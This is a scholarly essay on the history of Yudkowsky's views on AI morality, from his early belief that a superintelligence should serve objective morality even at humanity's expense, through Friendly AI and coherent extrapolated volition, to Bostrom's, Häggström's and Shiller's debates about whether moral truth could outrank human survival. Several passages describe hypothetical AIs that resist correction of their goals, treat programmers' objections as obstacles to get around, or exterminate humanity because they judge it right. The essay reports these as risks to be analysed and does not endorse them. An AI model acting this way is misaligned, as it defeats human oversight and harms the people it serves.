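The Singularity Institute began in July 2000 as an organisation for building a seed AI. The date comes from a note Yudkowsky added to *The Plan to Singularity*, in the copy he last modified in April 2001. In the older text of the *Plan*, the seed AI was to improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". The *Plan* defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, since nobody would then be left to create a superintelligence. Billions of human deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". By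 this definition, a superintelligence that replaced humanity would not be a complete failure, because it would itself be intelligent life.

According to the note, a private team would now write the seed AI, and the Institute no longer planned to use the open-source method. Yudkowsky attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might allow a smaller effort to succeed, and did not give safety as a reason.

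Designing for human survival began as a fallback in case there was no objective morality. Yudkowsky described this in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a 2008 essay on Read the Sequences. In 2000, he thought he had proved that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could justifiably object to the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life was meaningless.

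His premises supplied a quick answer. If nothing is right, respecting people's wishes isn't right either. But people with such wishes would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that honoured what they wanted. Their opposition would hinder his project in the case he cared about, where life does have a meaning.

This argument was consistent with his own arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the project has a 60% chance of success if nobody opposes it and 50% if people do. A fallback that takes effect only if nothing has value would not change what the AI does if something does have value, and by preventing opposition it would raise the chance of success in that case by ten points. He could therefore adopt it without giving up any premise of the early view. Respect for human rights as a starting value had been harder for him to accept, because it might conflict with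 what the AI worked out for itself.

Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, the Institute's first funder, who would probably prefer not to die even if life had no meaning. He felt that someone who helps out of altruism should never have reason to regret it. He ruled out hiding the problem from Atkins, partly because humans are poor deceivers and somebody might invent a real lie detector within thirty years.

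He then had to say what the fallback contained. He had never needed to describe what was "right" while it meant whatever a superintelligence would discover, but the fallback was for the case where there was nothing to discover. He already believed that AI programmers should think in concepts they can write into a computer, and that a suggestive variable name, such as HAPPINESS, does not tell a program what happiness is. So he could not write "do what is right" and leave the rest to the machine. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he called this his first attempt to think technically about putting a morality into an AI. He thought doing the work mattered far more than his reason for starting it.

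The fallback also let him change his mind gradually. If his confidence in an objective morality fell from 90% to 10%, the chance that the fallback would be needed would rise from 10% to 90%, but the design could stay the same. The summary of the next essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a notice for a later group reading, describes Friendly AI at this stage as a contingency plan that gave him a line of retreat.

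Yudkowsky's posts from 2000 do not entirely fit this account. He had already proposed a fallback of this kind on 12 March 2000, when he described a Sysop that would follow its original instructions "for lack of anything better to do". The Institute was not founded until four months later, but in the 2008 essay Atkins is already funding it when Yudkowsky thinks of the fallback. Atkins may have promised money earlier, or thinking about him may have led Yudkowsky to work out an idea he already had. The post is better evidence of when Yudkowsky had the idea, though his motive is recorded only in the essay.

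He later recalled this as "one tiny lonely thought", but by March 1999 Bostrom and Fabulich had both told him that people have reason to want to survive, whatever a superintelligence concludes. By October 2000 the Institute was stating publicly that its design would be friendly to humanity.

### The halfway position of April 2001

The revision of *The Singularitarian Principles* dated 19 April 2001 contains both the old belief and the new programme, and it was written at the time rather than recalled later. Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that super-ethical meant kind and loving. He marked the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown", and added that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". So nine months after the founding of the Institute, he still thought that a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical,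 and he had already expressed his doubt about kindness in September 1998.

In his hopes, as in the fallback, what humans want decided the matter only if no objective morality existed. He still refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good, and he would choose Apotheosis as the meaning of life only if there was no ultimate good. The Shiva-Singularity passage also remains in this revision, although he had updated other passages to take account of Friendly AI.

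Two remarks in the *Principles* point towards Yudkowsky's later position. One mentions "volition-based Friendliness", under which an AI of enormous power might still respect the choices of all sentient minds. The other concerns moral progress. Yudkowsky thought that almost everybody in the past, including his earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they lacked arguments that nobody had yet found. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found as he had already discovered. He therefore wrote that a Friendly AI had to be at least as good at philosophy as humans, and that specifying one brand of altruism was not enough.

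In 1998 much the same thought had led him to keep human values out of AIs altogether. By 2001 he wanted to give the AI some human values and the ability to improve on them.

### What "Creating Friendly AI" changed

"Creating Friendly AI" first circulated in the same week, and version 1.0 followed on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. Because the definition covers systems far beyond the human level, he excluded any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, and he advised designers to assume that nobody can hold an AI back by force.

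The design changed in how the AI treats the goals its programmers give it. In an ordinary program, the stated goal is correct by definition. Under the heading "external reference semantics", Yudkowsky described an AI that instead treats the stated goal as an approximation of what its programmers meant, and corrects it as it learns more about their meaning.

Suppose that programmers tell an AI to raise the satisfaction that users report, and the AI comes up with a plan to flatter them. It gives a credence of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the programmers meant real satisfaction and 0.2 to the hypothesis that they meant only the reports. It expects a 90% chance of an objection to flattery under the first hypothesis and a 5% chance under the second. The programmers do object. The AI's credence that they meant real satisfaction should then be

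(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.72 ÷ 0.73,

or about 99%, so it drops the plan. An AI whose goal is simply to raise the reports can learn exactly the same thing about its programmers. But for that AI their objection is only an obstacle, and it may look for a way round them.

This design addresses the warning Yudkowsky had given in 1999, that an AI with an error in its goals will not want to correct it. It also keeps much of the interim goal system, in which the AI pursued an unknown goal G and could use its programmers' instructions as evidence about G. In the new design, G is what the programmers meant. The AI can investigate that by asking them, reading their notes and watching how they react, whereas the earlier AI had no test for recognising the true goal.

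An AI that understands its makers' reasons can sometimes settle questions they disagree on. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side is safer. It would not have to favour either party, because it could decide from their shared aim and the accident figures.

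He then went further and described a truly perfect Friendly AI, which would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book, *Creating Friendlier AI*, on a completely different philosophical basis, the AI would be intelligent enough to redesign itself along those lines.

If all the programmers are wrong because they have missed a moral fact, the AI has to find that fact, and the early view could return. In describing the ideal, Yudkowsky did not say whether such facts exist. He allowed for the possibility that "what's needed isn't 'Friendliness' at all", which could include an objective morality with no place for friendliness. But he also wrote that an AI that people should trust more than its programmers would still match the intuitive aspects of friendliness, "such as not killing off humans".

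By the standards of 1998, that condition was a coercion, because an AI that started without values could not have reached it by reasoning. It broke with the early view, but only to a limited extent, because he was describing perfection before considering what designers might have to give up.

An AI built to this design could still act on the early view. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to respect its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about how independent of them it should become. Those programmers might sincerely want it to serve the ultimate good whatever the consequences, as he did in the *Principles* that April. An AI that understood them perfectly would then sacrifice humanity if it discovered that the ultimate good required this. The new design made it possible to give an AI a lasting concern for humans, but whether the AI had one still depended on what its programmers wanted.

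### From the meaning of life to the origin of the question

In January 2002 Yudkowsky had still not disowned his old argument. A correspondent had asked him a series of questions about the purpose of life, including why people do not just wipe everyone out to solve all their problems. On 25 January Yudkowsky told him, for the second time, to read the Meaning of Life FAQ, which he called "a bit obsolete" in light of "Creating Friendly AI". That understated the difference between the two, because in the FAQ he had claimed that an AI with a blank slate could reason its way to goals.

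Four days later Yudkowsky suggested approaching the same question by finding out what makes humans ask it. Evolution has no deeper intentions, yet it accidentally produced creatures that look for a meaning of life instead of being content with their inbuilt goals. Anyone who understood how this happened would understand the question. He thought the moral rules encoded in human genes were much less important here than the adaptations people use to argue about morality and choose between moralities. But he added that until someone worked this out, nobody could say for sure that the question had no real answer.

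These posts are consistent with his later memory of the period. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that he was fighting a rearguard action in 2001. He admitted that a different scenario was becoming more probable, but never said outright that he had been wrong, and he found new justifications for the same plan whenever somebody challenged it. A person in that state might well keep recommending the FAQ. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (also 2008), he recalled that he had begun thinking technically about AI morality full-time, which is consistent with the nearly book-length "Creating Friendly AI".

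According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recognised his past mistakes when he imagined an optimization process, which steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. A chess program is a small example. One part predicts the positions that each move could lead to, another scores those positions, and the program plays the move with the best prospects.

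In the 1990s he had thought of "should" as an essence that motivates any mind that understands it. A chess program has no part where such an essence could act, and once he pictured a superintelligence as the same kind of machine on a vast scale, he had no reason to expect it to have such a part either. Its designers would have to put concern for humans into the standard it uses to rank outcomes. The orthogonality thesis later stated a similar idea in general form.

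Judging from the documents, this change appears to have come between January 2002 and May 2004. In January 2002 he explained a human question in terms of human evolution, but left open whether it had a real answer. By May 2004 he was writing that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the machine than "superintelligence".

### Bostrom's statement of 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a position close to the one Yudkowsky was moving towards. He kept the early view's premise that a superintelligence could answer moral questions better than humans, in so far as those questions have correct answers that one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence. But he held that its designers would choose its original motivations. He thought a superintelligence could possibly want only to make as many paperclips as possible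 and resist every attempt to change this goal.

He therefore recommended friendliness as the top goal, with a significant share of the benefits going to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures. He thought that if the benefits were vast, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so ensuring that everyone received something mattered more than how people divided the benefits. He expected a friendly superintelligence to keep this goal, because a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. His view on this had changed little since his exchanges with Yudkowsky in 1998 and 1999.

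A goal that lasts will also preserve any mistake in it. Bostrom warned that the makers might build a superintelligence that serves only themselves, that a programming error might produce the paperclip maker, or that the machine might create a world that looks attractive now but lacks something essential to human flourishing. To reduce the risk, he suggested leaving some of the work of stating the goal to the superintelligence. When people were unsure how to evaluate an outcome, they could ask it to estimate how they would have judged the outcome if they had thought for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence.

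This suggestion resembles the proposal that Yudkowsky published the following year. It is hard to say who influenced whom, because Bostrom cited "Creating Friendly AI" when he recommended friendliness, and Yudkowsky had already written about volition-based Friendliness in 2001. They also agreed more about timing than they had in the 1990s. Bostrom thought the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

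### Coherent extrapolated volition

By May 2004 Yudkowsky regarded human extinction as the ordinary result of carelessness. At the start of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he called wiping out humanity an easier problem than Friendly AI. An AI that programmers reward by pressing a button when it pleases them may fill the Solar System with ever larger records of its total reward, and one trained to make people smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. In 1998 he had feared that superintelligences might kill everyone because it was right or efficient, and had hoped that something better would follow, but nobody would think the smiley faces better than humanity.

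Yudkowsky needed a goal that would not go wrong in this way, and he based it on what people want. In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. An AI that gave Fred box A would follow his decision but fail to help him.

#### Whose wishes count and how the AI extrapolates them

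The proposal covers all humans alive when the AI starts running. The programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's because they are, as he put it, "ordinary shmucks". He did not give chimpanzees a vote at the start, but the human voters could decide to include them later.

An AI of this kind would predict what people would want after four changes:

- They know more. Fred asks for box B because he knows where the diamond is.
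- They think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way if she thought about it for another week.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. If his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing, he would reject the decision if he hated less. The AI does not count it as part of what he wants.
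- They have grown up farther together. People change their minds by living and arguing with others, so the AI should not predict what each of them would conclude alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. "Spread" is how uncertain the prediction is. "Muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with it at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one.

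He wanted distance to weaken a command much more than a warning. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. An AI should not then make everyone fill their lives with cheesecake, but it would have a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

#### When wishes conflict

The AI would act only where extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough, which Yudkowsky called coherence. He did not want a simple majority vote. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Preventing a particular outcome would take less agreement than bringing one about. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

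He expected extrapolation to remove many conflicts, because some disagreements rest on factual errors and others on impulses people would rather not have. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of those who love everyone add up. But he did not assume that people would agree. If humanity turned out to want nothing in common, the AI should fail visibly and safely, because a forced answer would not reflect what humanity wants.

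Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky had second thoughts and left his correction in the published text. He distinguished between the AI's starting procedure and a good world to live in. The starting procedure is meant to find out what people want, and they may want to replace it. Rules that require compromise suit a world people live in, but at the start they might make it too hard to agree on better rules. He added that for all he knew he would scrap the whole idea in 2005.

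The worst case Yudkowsky considered was that only 20% of people care about kindness. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because this would not harm the 80%. He called this "a real possibility". He refused to rule it out with a built-in list of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten.

Instead he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only accept or reject it. If the first attempt failed, the programmers might try another reasonable way of asking what humanity wants, but he thought they should have no more than about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes would give them only about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of extra influence over the future, but if they tried many versions, they could pick the one that suited them.

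#### Leaving the AI to find the right answer

Yudkowsky wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," meaning that an AI's programmers have to supply a procedure that already works well enough to answer very complex questions. He made the same point to a reader who believed that some rights are inalienable whatever anyone thinks of them. A Friendly AI (FAI) would have to learn about such rights from the people who believe in them, since the belief "isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it."

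He still allowed for the possibility of a moral truth to discover. If some moral argument is so self-evident that any open-minded human who hears it must accept it, extrapolated humans would accept it too, and the AI would act on its conclusion. He did not expect this to happen and thought it quite unlikely that a single grand theory existed for everyone to find.

This reversed his priorities from 2000 and 2001, when the AI was to serve objective morality, with human wishes as the fallback. Now it was to serve extrapolated human wishes, and an objective morality could affect its choices only if the extrapolated humans found it convincing. He now asked only what would persuade humans, whereas in the 1990s he had expected moral truth to compel every sufficiently intelligent mind.

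He even gave up the idea that the right answer must be unique. Programmers could define "what people want" in several satisfactory ways, and these might lead the AI to different final rules, each best by its own standard. This did not bother him much, as long as people ended up with a good place to live.

Human survival had also become a goal of the design. The first aim he listed was to defend humans, their future and their "humane nature", by which he meant what humans wish they were. He wrote that the trillions of people who could live later might seem to outweigh the six billion then alive, but that the six billion carried the "seed complexity" from which that future would grow. On this later view, a successor without human values would have lost most of what he wanted to save, whereas on the early view humanity was dispensable once it had created its successor.

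### Where his accounts and the archive disagree

Yudkowsky briefly described his change of mind in the 2004 essay. He wrote that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked", which led him to believe he could create a Friendly AI by building a powerful self-improving process and waving it "cheerily on its way". He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He was born on 11 September 1979, so he made the mistake before September 1996 and admitted the problem between September 1999 and September 2000, which fits the timing of both the Sysop proposal and the founding of the Institute.

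But the two accounts differ about his first doubt. In 2004 he recalled asking what would happen if the programmers got it wrong the first time, and then realising that an AI with a fixed goal would not let anyone correct it. In 2008 he recalled wondering about people who want to live even if life is meaningless. He may have had both thoughts within a few months, but the first is about his own possible error and the second is about a conflict with other people.

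The 2004 account also simplifies what happened. Yudkowsky claimed that he had not spent "even a fraction of a second" planning a new world order and had looked for ways to refer the question back to humanity. But the Sysop of March 2000 was a plan for a world order, with rules about uploading and harm, and "Creating Friendly AI" has a section on it. Until 2001, he referred the question to the ultimate good first and to humanity second. On this point, the 2004 account is less reliable than the later recollection, even though it was closer to the events.

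The 2008 essays distort the period before 2000. *That Tiny Note of Discord* presents Yudkowsky in 2000 as mostly the same as in 1997 until he has the new thought. The posts show that his views had already changed. In September 1998 he stopped counting on superintelligences to be kind, in February 1999 he accepted Bostrom's proposal for a starting value, and in March 1999 he separated the interim goal system from objective morality. He kept the main belief through each change, but together the changes had removed much of the support for it before the Institute existed.

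He had reason to tell a simpler story in 2008 because he wanted to teach a lesson. He said he was addressing people who hoped to build AIs and had clever reasons for not thinking about Friendly AI. A story in which one small question leads to the truth suits that purpose. It may still be true, but there is more reason to doubt the role he gives that question than the events he describes.

### What changed his mind

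Argument alone does not explain when the belief was given up. Bostrom pointed out in December 1998 that a machine might know what is good without caring about it, and Fabulich raised the problem of agent-relative value three months later. Yudkowsky answered both objections but kept the belief.

He later gave a plausible reason for this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on Read the Sequences. He wrote that he had been good at refuting positions but had applied the skill only to other people's. He asked whether he was allowed to hold a belief he liked, but whether he was forced to hold one he disliked. Someone who reasons this way can lose an argument without noticing. The fallback escaped scrutiny because it left his conclusion intact.

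The objections may still have had a delayed effect. Bostrom had already told him much of what he came to believe, including that designers choose an AI's values, that these values can last, and that an AI should follow its makers' intentions. He could have reached these views independently, and he does not credit Bostrom in these accounts of the change. But he had debated these points with Bostrom for months, so it would be surprising if the exchanges had contributed nothing.

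The discipline of designing something explains more, if the claim is kept narrow. Yudkowsky had been designing AIs since at least 1998, and the interim goal system was itself a design. That work did not undermine the early view, because the design left the true goal blank. He had to say what a machine should protect, and how it would recognise it, only when he tried to specify a morality for the fallback. "Creating Friendly AI" followed within about a year, so the archive supports the sequence he described, although it cannot show what he was thinking.

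He finally gave up the main plan, rather than just improving the fallback, because he had come to think of the mind as a physical process. One can design a good fallback and still hope that moral truth will make it unnecessary, but that hope depended on seeing morality as mysterious. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalled treating the existence of the universe, conscious experience and morality as three linked "hard problems" whose solutions lay beyond human concepts. He had even suspected that consciousness required new physics, perhaps with loops in time.

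By 2004 he held that every statement humans make about morality has a physical explanation, and that having one does not weaken the statement. He then no longer needed a superintelligence to find an answer humans could not reach. This explanation of his change of view fits the documents well, since the evolutionary account appears in January 2002 and discussion of optimization processes by May 2004.

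His fear of being wrong is less useful for explaining why he abandoned the early view, because he had felt much the same fear all along. He changed his mind about who could correct the mistake. In 1998 he wanted to leave the choice to a superintelligence because he feared that human morality was wrong. In 2004 he feared that any principles he wrote down would be wrong, so he wanted to leave the choice to humanity as it would be if it knew more.

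The belief that an error could be final does seem to have been new. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky traced his folly to a reluctance to accept that things could really turn out wrong. He had never said outright that they couldn't, and he had often written that humanity might die. But in his earlier scenarios, a superintelligence that killed everyone was probably doing the right thing, so even the worst outcome had a purpose. Once he thought that a programmer's mistake could destroy everything of value and put nothing in its place, he had a much stronger reason to get the design right before anyone ran it.

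## Whether moral truth could still outrank human survival

The early view held that a superintelligence would do what is right without anybody designing it to, and that it should do what is right even at humanity's expense. Either belief could be true without the other. By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer believed that machines become moral by themselves. But designers could still give a machine the goal of doing whatever is right, and they would then have to decide whether to run it when it might conclude that humanity should not survive.

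So a person can reject the early view's claim that a superintelligence would act on moral truth (claim 3) and still believe that what is right may not include human survival (claim 4) and that, if it doesn't, humans should accept their end (claim 5).

### Yudkowsky's theory of "right"

In 2008, Yudkowsky held that there is no moral truth outside human values that could overrule them. He recalled in *The Meaning of Right*, published that year, that he had once thought it his duty to obey an external morality, "a great light in the sky", as soon as he discovered it. He now thought he would have no moral reason to obey such a light even if he found one.

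Yudkowsky began with a simple planning machine whose only purpose is to save children. The machine looks for situations in which a child survives, then works backwards and labels every action that leads to one. If flipping a switch would stop a train and save a child on the tracks, then flipping the switch gets the label. The label means "leads to a child living". Yudkowsky thought that the human word "should" works in much the same way but stands for a far longer list, which includes whether people survive, are happy, control their own lives and get justice. The list also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. Nobody can write it down, because it is too long and people cannot inspect their own brains.

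On this view, "right" names a fixed standard, not whatever someone happens to want. If somebody slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because the word would still refer to the standard you use now, which counts deaths against an action. You might kill someone, but something other than morality would be controlling you. Similarly, a cosmic rule in favour of killing babies would be a strange fact about the cosmos, and people would still have to decide whether to follow it.

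His main evidence that morality has no outside source was that evolution explains where human morality came from. A moral realist can reply that evolution also explains why people can count, and that this does not make arithmetic a human invention.

Some readers thought the theory was relativism under another name. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, which Yudkowsky published in August 2008, a reader, apparently Allan Crossman, pointed out that relativists need not be selfish; they only deny that there is a universal standard for moral claims. The commenter granted that an act can be good, as a matter of fact, by the standard a particular person cares about, but saw no objective way to show that one such standard is more correct than another.

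The essay already contained a reply to a similar charge, that if "right" is a mere preference, anything that anybody wants is right. Yudkowsky compared two calculators. An ordinary calculator is built to compute the sum when someone enters 2 + 3. The other is built to compute what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky argued that humans resemble the ordinary calculator, because they ask what will keep their friends from getting hurt, not what they are going to decide, and they can get the answer wrong.

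The comparison shows that the theory does not make people infallible, but it does not answer Crossman. If one ordinary calculator adds 2 and 3 while another multiplies them, the first displays 5 and the second 6, and neither has made a mistake. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence for machines. He wrote that no moral argument would move a mind that only wants paperclips, and told readers who hoped for a universal morality that he could not give it back to them. He expected far more agreement among humans, because their minds are built alike.

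Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky is not a relativist because he can call a paperclip machine an abomination, which a relativist supposedly cannot. But the machine could condemn humans just as accurately by its own standard. Yudkowsky's theory is relativism if that means no moral standard has authority over every possible mind, but not if it means people are right whatever they believe.

The theory removes one way morality could require human extinction, but does not guarantee human survival. Yudkowsky wrote that for any part of what is right, one can imagine another part that overrides it. For example, he judged that it would be wrong to pull a child off the train tracks if doing so made everyone on Earth unable to love. Human survival could similarly conflict with other things humans value.

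The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky about a woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everybody's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's standard includes her openness to those arguments, so it may well be that she should maximise everyone's pleasure. By the same reasoning, if the arguments humans would accept after full reflection favour replacing humanity with better beings, then replacing humanity is right in Yudkowsky's sense of the word.

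Yudkowsky therefore kept versions of claims 4 and 5, but he now held that only human values could provide a reason for humanity to end. He kept claims 1 and 2 to the extent that moral statements can be true and a superintelligence could learn what is right by studying people. He rejected claim 3 because a machine could learn what is right without caring about it, and claim 6 because programmers have to make the machine care about human values.

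### Bostrom on machines that do what is right

Bostrom took the possibility of a conflict between morality and human interests more seriously. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked what goal people should give a superintelligence if they could give it any goal. He thought they would probably choose badly if they chose directly, because no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. As in 2003, he preferred to leave part of the decision to the superintelligence. This preference relies on a cautious version of claim 2.

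One proposal he discussed, which he called moral rightness, is to build an AI with the goal of doing what is morally right and let it work out what that is. The AI might first learn human language well enough to understand what people mean by "morally right". It could then study what rightness is and which actions are right. If it concluded that there are no suitable moral truths, it could carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead, or shut itself down.

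This is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2000 and 2001, except that the designers have to make the AI want to do what is right.

Moral rightness has some advantages over CEV. The designers of a CEV machine have to decide whose wishes count and how much agreement the machine needs before it acts. These choices could have bad effects, such as letting a minority of the people whose wishes count block protection for animals or digital minds. A machine that does what is right would not need these choices, and it would behave well even if humanity's improved wishes turned out to be horrible.

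The obvious disadvantage is that philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, and a machine with the wrong definition might do terrible things. Bostrom thought that the terms in CEV, such as "more the people we wished we were", might be just as hard to define. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a response to Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) disputed that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine. But even if Davis is right, that would not remove Bostrom's deeper worry that a machine might do exactly what is right and that this might be extremely bad for us.

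#### Moral permissibility

Bostrom also considered a less demanding goal, which he called moral permissibility. The AI would consider only morally permissible actions and choose one that humanity's CEV prefers. It would shut down if moral realism was false, if the instruction had no clear meaning, or if creating such an AI was morally impermissible.

How much this protects humans depends on which moral theory is true. Suppose the AI has two plans. One produces 100 units of happiness and kills everyone now alive, and the other produces 99 units and lets them live. Humanity's CEV is to live. If morality only requires the AI to respect a few basic limits, and the second plan respects them, the AI can choose it. But if morality always requires the best possible result and only happiness counts, the plan that kills everyone is the only permissible one, whatever people would prefer.

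Bostrom's example was hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an act is right only if no other possible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory were true, an AI built to do what is right might turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom pointed out that people would lose more than an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them much longer and richer lives.

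One might try to avoid choosing between morality and human wishes by telling the AI to do whatever we have most reason to ask of it. Bostrom warned that some philosophers think people always have most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, this instruction amounts to telling the AI to do what is morally right, and it carries the same risk to human survival.

#### The Milky Way reserve

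Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people reserve a small part of the universe, such as the Milky Way, for themselves and other animals, leaving a hundred billion other galaxies for producing pleasure. He said he was inclined to prefer this arrangement. He admitted that anyone who prefers it does not put acting permissibly above everything else, but thought they could still place great weight on morality.

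The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubted this. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014), he imagined Bostrom writing the last lines of the superintelligence's program and choosing whether to keep the Milky Way reserve. The other galaxies fare the same either way, so only what happens in the Milky Way is relevant to the choice. Häggström noted that nobody can excuse a murder by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. The reserve might allow 10²⁴ beings to thrive, while without it there might be 10⁴⁵ beings who are even happier. He thought choosing the reserve would be worse than all other immoral acts on Earth by many orders of magnitude.

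Bostrom's reserve takes up about one part in a hundred billion, which makes him sound like a man who gives away all but one cent of a billion dollars. But in Häggström's example, the reserve could support a billion trillion lives for each one it supports now. If hedonistic consequentialism is true, keeping the reserve would be as wrong as Häggström says. That doesn't show that Bostrom gives morality little weight, because a person can make enormous sacrifices for morality and still refuse to give up everything. Häggström shared the preference for the reserve and did not know what he would do.

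Bostrom had another argument for compromise, which might persuade even a strict hedonist. If the morally best plan is so demanding that nobody will carry it out, it may be morally better to promote a plan that is nearly as good and has a real chance of adoption. If a plan without a reserve has a 1% chance of adoption and a plan with one has a 50% chance, the reserve makes the expected amount of pleasure about fifty times greater, because it reduces the amount by only a negligible fraction. But this argument doesn't apply to the programmer in Häggström's example, who needs nobody's support.

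In a footnote, Häggström described a worse possibility. An AI might find out that every conscious being suffers more than it enjoys, although evolution has led people to believe that they are happy. The best achievable balance of pleasure over suffering would then be zero, in a world with no conscious beings, so the AI would try to exterminate them. Yudkowsky had hoped in 1998 that something greater would follow humanity. In this case nothing greater would, but according to claim 5 humans should still accept their end.

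Someone who builds a moral rightness machine without a reserve keeps every claim of the early view except claim 3, and designs the machine to do what claim 3 predicted. Moral permissibility leads to the same result whenever only one action is permissible. Bostrom's preference is compatible with claims 1, 2 and 4 but conflicts with claims 5 and 6. He took much the same position against Yudkowsky in 1998.

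### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts the sacrifice that Bostrom wanted to avoid, and his reasons do not depend on an unknown moral truth. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people should bring about human extinction to make room for these creatures.

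He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural minds, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and decline in old age.

Shiller then adds a moral principle, that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to damage the future climate for our own economic gain, even though our choices affect which people are born, so those who suffer might otherwise never have existed. The choice must then be wrong because it leads to a future with less well-being, not because it makes any particular person worse off. Shiller sees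 no good way to accept this reason against making the future worse while denying that we have a similar reason to make it better.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu had already argued that parents should select the child expected to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference whether that child is made of silicon. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so he argues that people should have artificial children instead of human ones if the artificial children would have much better lives with the same resources.

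Under Shiller's proposal, humanity could die out gradually as each generation had fewer children than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not defend forcing this on people now alive, or ask anyone to commit suicide. He leaves open whether people have a duty to carry out the proposal, and does not want to bar anyone from having natural children. He claims only that dying out this way would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

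He answers three objections:

- Human imperfections may give life depth. Shiller replies that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans had exactly the right ones. Designers could give artificial creatures whatever weaknesses and obstacles make a life better.

- Medicine might perfect humans instead. Shiller expects it to be easier to design new creatures than to repair old ones, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.

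- Humans add to the diversity of the world. He thinks that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

Allowing a token human population to survive weakens the case for complete extinction. The argument also depends on humans and artificial minds competing for the same resources. They would compete on a crowded Earth, but if the artificial minds could settle other stars, an Earth kept for humans would take up a tiny part of what was available. Bostrom and Häggström disagreed about whether that tiny part matters.

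The assumption about consciousness is riskier. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an artificial future is worth 300 if the new creatures are conscious but 0 if they are not. Replacement then has the higher expected value once the chance of consciousness exceeds one third. At 40% its expected value is 120, but there is a 60% chance of a civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Shiller calls it very reasonable to hold that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. He answers only that this leaves the moral question open and that later discoveries might remove the doubt. The possibility of such discoveries is a good reason to wait for them before letting the human population disappear.

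Shiller may also underestimate how much people now alive would lose if humanity ended, since many of them care about its continuing. He compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. But racial bias leads people to treat others unjustly, and a couple can want human grandchildren without wronging anybody.

Shiller holds a stronger form of claim 4, because he thinks we can already see that human survival may not be for the best. He treats claim 5 as a recommendation rather than a requirement. His argument doesn't need claims 2 and 3, since humans do the moral reasoning and design the successors. It doesn't support claim 6, because he wants people to choose their successors' traits carefully and objects to replacing anyone by force.

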